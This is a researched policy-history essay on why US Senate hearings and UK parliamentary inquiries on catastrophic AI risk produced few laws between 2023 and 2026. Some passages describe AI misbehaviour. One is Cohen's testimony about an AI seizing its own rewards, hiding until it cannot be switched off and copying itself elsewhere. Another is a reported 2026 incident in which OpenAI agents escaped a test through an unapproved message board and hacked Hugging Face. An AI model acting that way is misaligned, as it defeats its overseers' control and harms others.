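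The senators didn't always understand warnings as the witnesses meant them. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably something else, which he hadn't named. Altman then told the senators that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", without describing how.

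### What changed by July

When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, Blumenthal opened by describing an out-of-control AI that copied itself and made pandemic viruses. A second *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency. He had changed his mind in ten weeks, and the first hearing was only one possible cause. Between the two hearings, the heads of the main AI companies had signed the statement on extinction, and four days before the second, seven companies had made their voluntary commitments to the White House.

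Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most specific warning of the day. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he sorted the dangers by when they might arrive. He said bias and false information were already present. He considered autonomous systems that threatened humanity a long way off and hard to legislate for, so he thought it best to approach them through nearer problems. He concentrated on what might happen within two to three years.

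Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the knowledge that an attacker can't find in textbooks. The models filled in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from the recent pace of improvement and saw a substantial risk that later models would fill in all of them. He wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology overseeing the process. He said this could slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary.

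Amodei didn't ask for licences, and he told Hawley that he didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests. Required testing would still work much like licensing, since a company couldn't sell a model until the model passed. But a government can withdraw a licence from a company, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed licensing the month before.

The two academics at the July hearing were less hesitant. Yoshua Bengio wanted licences for people and organisations, and guessed that the right rules could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. Stuart Russell supported licences, an agency and a requirement that companies withdraw any system that broke the rules. Before the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal, who had read their written statements, named licensing, outside testing and transparency as points of growing agreement. Hawley doubted that any of it would matter, because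 the Senate had talked about controlling big technology companies for years with "absolutely zero movement".

### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

The two senators announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Blumenthal's office published the framework, which is short enough to compare with the testimony almost line by line.

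| | What witnesses asked for | Framework, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Developers above a threshold of compute or capability (Altman) | Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for risky uses such as facial recognition |
| Who grants it | A new agency (Altman, Bengio, Russell) | An independent oversight body |
| Testing | Models must pass before release (Altman, Amodei) | Companies must have a testing programme |
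| Outside checks | Independent audits (Altman, Bengio) | The oversight body may audit companies |
| Reporting of serious failures | Yes (all three July witnesses) | Yes |
| Weapons | Biological misuse first (Amodei) | No mention |

The framework went further than Altman in one respect, because it covered GPT-4, which by his account needed no licence. It was weaker on testing than Amodei's standard, which would have stopped the release of a model with alarming test results. Under the framework, a company with such results might still have kept its licence if it had a programme for managing the risk. Other parts, on children, deepfakes and companies' legal liability, reflected the senators' long-standing concerns. The framework did not mention the threat of extinction, which had filled much of the July hearing.

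By September, senators could have got the idea of licensing from several sources, so the overlap doesn't show that they got it from Altman. Congressional staffers had seen a licensing plan a month before Altman testified, and RAND's Jeff Alstott described that plan in writing to other policy groups. In June, Dewey Murdick, head of the Georgetown think tank CSET, told the House Science Committee that the government might need a new body "to license AI software". One of Blumenthal's advisers had come from OpenAI.

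On 12 September 2023, Blumenthal told the next hearing, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The year ended without a licensing bill. In June, he and Hawley had introduced a narrower bill to make clear that AI companies can't use Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. On 13 December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected.

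### From a weapons warning to the Romney bill

The warning about weapons took a different route, through a Homeland Security subcommittee led by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican. Hassan opened its hearing of 19 September 2023 by saying that Congress had paid less attention to "so-called catastrophic risks", such as AI that helps terrorists make unconventional weapons (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

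Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at a Washington think tank, explained why AI might matter for biological weapons. During the Second World War the American biological weapons programme employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists, and officials thought it needed at least that many. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with a handful of scientists, though its attempts failed. Allen worried that technology keeps reducing the number of experts a group needs. The law also controls pathogens mainly by listing them, and a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

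Alstott told the subcommittee that existing AI could already help with a biological attack, and that RAND was testing how much by comparing teams with and without it. Murdick thought that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved attention first, because information about dangerous pathogens was already easy to get. In January 2024 RAND reported no statistically significant difference between the teams' plans. This supported Murdick's view for the models of 2023, but it didn't refute Amodei's forecast, which was about 2025 and 2026. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give serious help with biological weapons.

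Romney was alarmed and also pessimistic about what the Senate could do. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that senators weren't going to work out the technical stages and write a bill around them. "It is just not going to happen," he said. Seven months later, on 16 April 2024, he published a framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat; Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; and Angus King, an independent from Maine. It did much of what he had said senators wouldn't do, but covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats.

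| Alstott's advice, September 2023 | Romney group's framework, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them and check who uses them | Chip sellers and cloud companies check and report large customers |
| Developers protect powerful models from theft | Included |
| Independent assessors examine models before, during and after training, and can hold them back | Developers give notice of training and need a licence before release |
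| Companies share safety problems without legal penalty | Not included |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA check customers and screen orders | Not included |

Even the thresholds are close. Alstott suggested covering models several times larger than any that existed. The framework set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, although President Biden's executive order had adopted the same number after Alstott's suggestion and before the framework. Alstott also named four places where Congress could put the regulator: an independent agency, Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. The framework listed three of these as options.

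This is the closest match between a hearing and a proposal in the American record, but the hearing may not have caused it. In his opening remarks, before Alstott spoke, Romney listed an international agreement, a separate agency, expert testing before release and tracking of advanced chips as ideas he had heard. He mentioned "a lot of briefings from various luminaries" in technology. The hearing probably gave him details and put the advice on record, but private meetings had introduced him to the main ideas. Information also moved from closed meetings into open ones. Hassan asked Alstott about a researcher who had told senators at a private forum the week before that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI to give instructions for a biological weapon.

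The same group, now with Hassan, introduced a bill on 19 December 2024 to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review the safeguards of the largest models before release. The senators had called their framework a plan for "extreme AI risks", but they named the bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It lapsed when that Congress ended fifteen days later, the same day Romney retired.

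### "Doomsday" behind closed doors

While the committees held hearings, Chuck Schumer ran his nine Insight Forums. The eighth, on 6 December 2023, was officially titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Public accounts of the discussion come from written statements and what people told reporters afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports a clear split between participants who took the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously and others who doubted that AGI would exist soon. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped run the forums, told reporters that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and that senators needed a way to measure them.

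In his written statement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Malo Bourgon called for domestic regulation, an international coalition and control of computing hardware. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, thought the doomsday scenarios were implausible and wanted the government to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the fullest argument against alarm. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, ITIF's Omaar objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the British investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that April. She thought it used religious fear to polarise a technical question, and compared it with the scare over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some physicists had written that such machines might produce black holes,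 and newspapers had imagined one swallowing the Earth, but no such disaster happened.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists had evidence against the fear about black holes. Cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody has an equivalent record for machines more capable than people. Omaar herself accepted that some experts were worried, others weren't, and policymakers couldn't tell which group was right.

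Omaar's remedy was an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan who should be told. She preferred this to an AI version of the UN's climate panel, which she thought might reach a brittle consensus because there was too little research to review. The institute would have been cheap and useful, but it wouldn't have helped with the two dangers senators had heard most about, weapons and loss of control. A model can help someone make a weapon long before it matches people at everything, and people worried about loss of control want to act before such a system exists.

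Schumer planned for committees to start writing bills in early 2024. The roadmap that he, Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds published on 15 May 2024 proposed no licensing regime. It only encouraged committees to work out when the government should require evaluation of a model before release, to define artificial general intelligence and assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and to consider how to keep adversaries from getting what they would need for an AI-enhanced bioweapons programme. Its firmest figure was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence.

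### Four explanations for the missing law

No Senate committee is in charge of AI. The subcommittee that heard Altman deals with privacy, technology and the law, but a bill to license a whole industry would normally go to the Commerce Committee. Lawmakers also kept choosing different regulators. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body, while Romney's group settled on the Commerce Department. The Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024 would have given that department $2.4 billion a year for five years and made it responsible for evaluating AI risks, among other tasks. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. The 2022 act on catastrophic risk had no difficulty over jurisdiction because its sponsors led the committee that considered it. As majority leader, Schumer controlled the Senate's agenda and could have settled the question, but his roadmap returned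 it to the committees.

Lack of time in an election year explains why AI legislation failed as a low priority, but not why it was a low priority. The forums took up the autumn of 2023, and the roadmap appeared less than six months before the presidential election. But in the same spring Congress passed a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. That bill was attached to a foreign aid package and went from introduction to the president's signature in seven weeks.

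In 2023 AI companies disagreed publicly about regulation. OpenAI asked for licences, Anthropic for compulsory tests and IBM for neither, while investors such as Andreessen Horowitz opposed strict rules. Romney's bill lasted too briefly for opponents to need to defeat it. The industry's position hardened later. On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, where he, Microsoft's president and the heads of two other companies urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). Altman now said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", which Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called an about-face. This shift came after the Congress of 2023 and 2024 had failed to act, so it can help explain only what happened afterwards.

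**Fear of falling behind China.** The 2025 hearing was about winning a race with China, and Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. In 2023, competition with China had been used to argue both for and against regulation. Amodei wanted tighter control of chips to give America enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. Graham thought that rules without China would never quite work, but he concluded that international controls were needed and still wanted licences. The TikTok law shows that competition with China can also speed up regulation when the target is Chinese.

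The hearings of 2023 and 2024 probably produced no law mainly because committees were divided and no leader made a bill a priority. House Republican leaders, who could block anything the Senate passed, also did not want new AI regulation. The White House also reduced the urgency somewhat, because the voluntary commitments and then Biden's executive order gave senators partial versions of what they were debating. From 2025, the industry's new position and the race with China matter more.

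### The ideas come back

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on dangerous models on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would place a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The department would have 90 days to set it up, and companies that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). The bill covers loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon, which the 2023 framework had left out. On these points, the senators had moved closer to the July witnesses after two years. FedScoop contrasted the proposal with Trump's move away from the previous administration's emphasis on safety. The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's committee, which has taken no recorded action on it.

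A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics on 16 April 2026, soon after Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Representative Dave Min, quotes Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asking whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted substantial federal funding for safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, reversed the usual argument by warning that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on security. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat,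 had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

The executive branch was already influencing releases without a statute. In the summer of 2026, after the administration pressed OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 models, the company first offered them only to selected partners. It made them generally available once it had what it called a green light. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) adds that Commerce Department export controls briefly forced Anthropic to disable two of its models. In September Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed OpenAI's newest model, Astra. The process was voluntary, but "we of course did it," he told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The White House doesn't plan to publish its framework for these reviews. They resemble the licensing Altman described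 in 2023, but without public standards or independent audits, and a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has no statute to cite.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, as Romney's bill would have done, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

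- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it the nearest to what Altman asked for in 2023 and rejected in 2025.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

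Any of these proposals that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as Romney's did, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it to try again.

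## Why British inquiries produced reports but no statute

British MPs and peers heard much the same warnings as American senators, sometimes from the same people. The senators wrote bills, but a British select committee can only make recommendations, and the committees rarely recommended a law. Until 2026 none of them called for immediate legislation against catastrophic risk from AI, and the first committee to study AI in depth advised against regulating it as a single subject.

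| Inquiry | What it asked for | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Lords AI committee, April 2018 | No AI-specific regulation for now | Agreed |
| Lords risk planning committee, December 2021 | A chief risk officer for the government | Appointed a head of resilience instead |
| Commons science committee, August 2023 | A narrow AI bill that autumn | Left it out of the King's Speech |
| Lords communications committee, February 2024 | Warning signs for catastrophe, and plans for compulsory safety tests | Left the work to the AI Safety Institute |
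| Commons science committee, May 2024 | Readiness to legislate if voluntary promises failed | Labour promised a bill and hasn't introduced one |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | An AI bill and a single regulator | Stressed the role of existing regulators |
| Commons business committee, November 2026 | Legal powers over frontier AI developers | Reply due in January 2027 |

### Before ChatGPT

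The House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. It heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. Its report of April 2018 described artificial general intelligence as a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, treated it as a distant prospect and concentrated on narrow systems already in use. The peers thought films had given the public a false picture of AI. One of their five principles for a voluntary code was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. But they judged blanket AI regulation inappropriate at that stage and wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. The government agreed that June. MPs spent much of 2023 criticising this policy.

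Clement-Jones also co-chaired the all-party group on AI with Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP. A think tank, the Big Innovation Centre, ran the secretariat with money from corporate sponsors and published summaries of the meetings, which dealt mostly with jobs, skills, data and ethics. At a 2023 Science and Technology Committee hearing, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Metcalfe said he had started the group in 2016 because people were saying that AI would replace workers, including his constituents, but that six or seven years later he had "not really seen any impact".

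The all-party group for future generations was much closer to the people who worried about extinction. Cambridge students started it in 2017 with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its coordinator, Sam Hilton, had previously run London's effective altruism group. There are no transcripts of its roundtables, and its own staff wrote the fullest account of its influence, for supporters. They said the group had helped Martin Rees, the astronomer and co-founder of the Cambridge centre, win a Lords inquiry into how the government plans for extreme risks, which, if true, means its briefings led to a hearing rather than a law.

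That inquiry published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. The peers took evidence during the pandemic, and AI was only one of many dangers they considered. They complained that the government's main risk assessment looked just two years ahead, and asked for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, had asked for a chief risk officer that June in its report *Future Proof*. That report may have influenced the peers, but banks have had chief risk officers for decades, so other witnesses could easily have had the same idea. Ministers did not create the office, but they gave part of the job to a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office.

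### What two Oxford researchers told MPs

Before the Commons science committee held the first hearing of its AI inquiry, on 25 January 2023, its chair, the Conservative former minister Greg Clark, asked ChatGPT to suggest three questions for such an inquiry. The suggested questions covered ethics, jobs and balancing innovation against harm, but not catastrophe. They were so close to the committee's own that its clerks suspected ChatGPT had drawn on the inquiry's terms of reference. That is very unlikely, because the model was trained on text written before the inquiry existed and could not search the web at the time. The questions probably matched because they were obvious ones to ask.

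Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, raised the subject when the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked about risks to people in everyday life. He said that superhuman AI carried a risk of a different class, because "it could kill everyone". Cohen argued from the way developers train AI:

- Developers reward an AI for results they like, much as an owner trains a dog with treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to obey.
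- A bear trained in the same way would probably take the bag of treats by force.
- An AI able to gain power in the world could seize control of its own rewards. It would then direct as much energy as possible towards keeping that control, leaving none for people.

He thought lawmakers should stop trying to define AI, since nobody agreed on a definition, and instead write rules for agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Some of those designs would have to be banned, but AI that only predicts, or that imitates people, could stay legal. He expected countries to cooperate once they understood the danger, just as nobody would race to press a button on Mars marked "geopolitical dominance" if everyone knew it would kill everybody.

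Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, endorsed everything Cohen had said. He called the bleak scenario realistic, since AI might threaten people as people had threatened the dodo, and he described an arms race between the United States and China and among technology companies. He took some hope from the control of nuclear weapons. But Osborne had opened the session by recommending that governments judge AI case by case, and Clark took him to favour rules for applications. The government's own policy was roughly the same, and it doesn't cover a general model until someone puts it to a particular use. The transcript that contained the warning about extinction could therefore also be cited as expert support for that policy.

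Members were hard to persuade. Metcalfe, co-chair of the all-party group, asked whether people could simply pull the plug. Cohen replied that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising alarms while they could still switch it off, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this an "unrealistic scenario" and changed the subject, so he was no more receptive after six years of roundtables. Aaron Bell, another Conservative, compared the fear to the one about the particle accelerator at CERN. Cohen answered that a closer look had removed the worry about the accelerator but not the one about AI. He thought there was a small chance of such a system within five years, and that it might take sixty.

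### Twelve challenges and a small bill

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience sent written evidence to the Commons inquiry. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, co-wrote the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper. In *Future Proof*, the think tank had already asked the government to bring in technical experts, monitor the risks of AI, and keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The government did bring in technical experts in 2023, but it announced the money for them four months before the committee reported, so the inquiry can't have persuaded it.

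The committee's interim report, published on 31 August 2023, listed twelve challenges for AI governance, including bias, privacy, copyright, liability and jobs. The last was the "existential challenge". The MPs wrote that some people considered AI a major threat to human life and that, if this was a possibility, governance had to protect national security. They did not judge whether these people were right.

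The committee wanted a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech in November 2023, because a general election was coming and missing that session would delay legislation until 2025. But the example it gave was a duty, floated in the government's white paper that March, for existing regulators to have regard to the government's AI principles. This would have put no duty on OpenAI or Google. Even if the government had accepted the recommendation in full, the resulting law would have contained almost nothing about the danger Cohen described.

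### An institute that needed no act

Ministers had meanwhile acted without Parliament. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to build national capability in the technology. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the official statement listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, the investor who had written about "God-like AI" that spring, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth turned it into a safety research team, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, at the Bletchley summit in November, the AI Safety Institute.

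None of this needed a statute. As long as there is money in the budget, a minister can set up a team inside a department, hire scientists and invite companies to cooperate, but needs an act of Parliament to compel them.

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. The next morning MPs questioned Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak at the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official, according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clifford said companies should not test their models alone because they lacked the secret knowledge needed to judge the worst biological and cyber threats. He added that OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious rival at the time, but would be under much more pressure to release its next model early. Nine companies had therefore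 agreed to let governments test new models before release.

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the companies' agreement was binding. Clifford said the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had agreed in good faith. The Institute would receive the models in the form the public would use, and the companies would not train on its test questions. It had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a model, because Clifford thought this kind of testing didn't need them.

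Crouch asked why there was no bill. Mian replied that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark said Parliament was already updating the powers of the communications and competition regulators, and that it would be "the most bizarre remarkable coincidence" if not one regulator's powers needed adjusting for AI. Mian couldn't say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, and admitted that the decision on legislation was finely balanced.

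This defence had a large gap, because existing regulators might well cope with AI in medicine or banking, but none was responsible for frontier models. Clifford more or less conceded this when he said that AI would mostly increase the scale of familiar problems, with general-purpose AI as "the one exception". He and Mian offered the Institute as the response to that exception. Sunak had given a fuller reason for not legislating in an October speech, when he said that governments could not write sensible laws about something they didn't yet understand.

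Clark also pressed the two men on whether "safety" included biased algorithms, and they said it did. A government briefing for the summit had defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). This broad definition made the Institute appear to address most of the committee's twelve challenges. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit.

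### The Lords look three years ahead

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held its own inquiry into large language models that autumn. Its chair, the Conservative peer Tina Stowell, said at the first session that the inquiry would concentrate on the next three years (*Large language models*, 2023, transcript). This largely determined what the peers would conclude about extinction, because hardly anyone expected it by 2026.

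Hogarth, who testified at that session, thought AI was underhyped. The computing power behind a leading model had grown about 100 million times in a decade, and he thought it might grow up to another million times in the next. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, compared AI with IVF. After the first IVF birth in 1978, Britain took twelve years to hold an expert inquiry and pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and she warned that there wouldn't be so much time for AI.

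A week later the peers questioned Stuart Russell and Phil Blunsom, who disagreed less than the subject suggests. The transcript, also called *Large language models* (2023), shows Blunsom placing language models in the "limited risk" category, below nuclear proliferation and climate change. Russell did not completely disagree about the models of the day, but he thought they were one piece of a puzzle whose largest missing piece was the ability to make long-term plans in the real world. He said some of his colleagues expected to have only five years to prepare. Leslie Griffiths, a Labour peer, told Russell that he had "frightened the life out of me" while saying all this with a smile.

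Russell proposed regulating AI like nuclear power, where an operator must show that a reactor would fail less than once in 10 million years before construction may begin. He doubted that any developer could guarantee even that its model wouldn't copy itself, but he argued that regulators should set the requirement anyway and not tailor it to what companies could already meet. His proposal went well beyond the Commons committee's bill, and the British government never took it up.

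The evidence that most clearly affected the peers' recommendations came from Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, at the final session on 28 November 2023. According to the *Large language models* (2023) transcript, she was asked whether Britain had warning indicators for catastrophic AI, as it does for pandemics. McLean said it couldn't yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk". She could explain step by step how the previous day's swine flu case might become a pandemic. For AI, the Institute would have to work out what could go wrong and how to measure it, with experiments that others could reproduce.

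The committee's report of February 2024 asked the government to publish an assessment of the "engineering pathways" to catastrophic risk, with warning indicators. The wording is nearly McLean's own, and this is the closest match between testimony and recommendation in the British record. The peers considered a catastrophe possible but unlikely within three years. They were almost certain that an existential risk would not materialise in that time, and thought one highly unlikely within ten years. They asked for plans for compulsory tests of high-risk models, but considered broad legislation on language models premature. They felt that the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety, and warned about large companies gaining too much influence over the rules.

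McLean's honesty about the state of the science could support either legislating or waiting. Sunak argued that a government has trouble writing precise rules against a disaster when it can't describe how the disaster would happen. Negotiators in Brussels faced the same uncertainty at the same time and responded by requiring developers to investigate the risks themselves. The uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why Britain had no law, though it gave ministers a respectable reason to wait.

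### The bill that Labour promised

The Commons science committee had to rush out its final report on 28 May 2024 because Sunak had called an election six days earlier. Its members wrote that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary promises proved insufficient. After press reports that some developers had not honoured the Bletchley agreement, they also wanted ministers to name any that refused the Institute access to their models before release.

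Labour already had a firmer policy. In February Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, had promised to replace the voluntary agreement on testing with a legal requirement, and the party's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. So Kyle's promise can't have come from the Commons inquiry, although the inquiry's hearings may have helped make it respectable. In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024 the new government said that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, but it didn't list an AI bill among its measures for that session.

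That autumn Kyle, by then the minister responsible, said the bill would put the voluntary agreements into law and make the Institute independent. Then Donald Trump won the presidential election, and in early 2025 British newspapers reported that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in line with Washington. By June, after a long fight in the Lords over the use of creative work to train AI, ministers were talking about a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. It had many more opponents than the original short bill, which would have covered only a handful of companies.

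The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was by then preparing its own inquiry. On 17 December 2025 it heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP who had just received a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, asked them to rate their concern out of ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven" and Mollick four or five, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Yampolskiy wanted bans, monitoring and international cooperation like those for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

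Hardly any of this appears in the summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, and based its case on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy when AI harms them. That focus suits the committee's job, although Swayne had pointed out that extinction would violate the right to life. In the committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, described the country as "unprepared". The government replied six days after its 14 November deadline. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, campaigners still complained that there had been no reply, probably because they had drafted the letter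 earlier.

### A new prime minister and a letter from the Institute

Burnham took office in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings. That month several OpenAI agents got out of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Russell's missing piece was evidently less of an obstacle than in 2023. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who now chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also objected to Clifford's new lobbying job at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, which Onwurah called a clear conflict of interest.

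Narayan (2026) did not commit to a bill in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers couldn't agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

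*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the inquiry's first session, on 13 October, as a kind of cross-examination. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety, then OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to answer them, followed by the Institute and government officials. The committee published its report five weeks after that session, whereas the Commons science committee took 16 months from its first hearing to its final report in 2024.

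The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British law and practice on frontier AI. The government had no legal power to examine models, make companies report serious incidents, or stop a dangerous release. The AI Security Institute was not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation could not settle a disagreement between it and a company about whether a model was safe. Among other measures, the committee proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This is the closest any British inquiry has come to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, and it goes further because it includes a power to block deployment. A few weeks earlier, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had described the Institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew, because its access to the companies still depended on their goodwill.

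The Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November, the day before he appeared before the select committee chairs. It told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that this was speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go. Burnham read part of the letter aloud, according to Byrne's transcript, and called the day the start of a new conversation about AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sums up his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Loss of control, which a member of the science committee had dismissed as unrealistic in January 2023, was now the prime minister's main argument.

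Burnham still wanted international agreement before a domestic law, and Business Quarter reports that the government hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to set common standards. There is a practical case for this, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and a British law might annoy them without changing much. But the United States may not agree. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that in September he asked the UN General Assembly for a "single set of global principles and standards" a few hours after Trump told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Britain also does not have to wait, since the EU already imposes duties on American companies that sell in Europe, and the clause that the British government added to its cybersecurity bill in October would apply to foreign AI firms.

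### What moved ministers

Testimony shaped some of the wording in the committees' reports, such as the twelfth challenge and the engineering pathways, but had very little effect on what ministers did. Ministers made the main decisions of 2023 before the committees reported. Hogarth, Clifford and McLean were already working for the government when they testified, so the public hearings mostly let Parliament question advisers whom ministers had chosen.

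Private contact explains more. The prime minister began talking publicly about existential threats after meeting the heads of three AI companies, and announced the summit a fortnight later. But by then ChatGPT was six months old, the pause letter had appeared, and newspapers had covered the risk of extinction in Hogarth's article and others, so that meeting can't fully explain the shift. The reported links between Sunak's advisers and effective altruism also fit this sequence, and help explain why Britain's institute concentrated on frontier AI.

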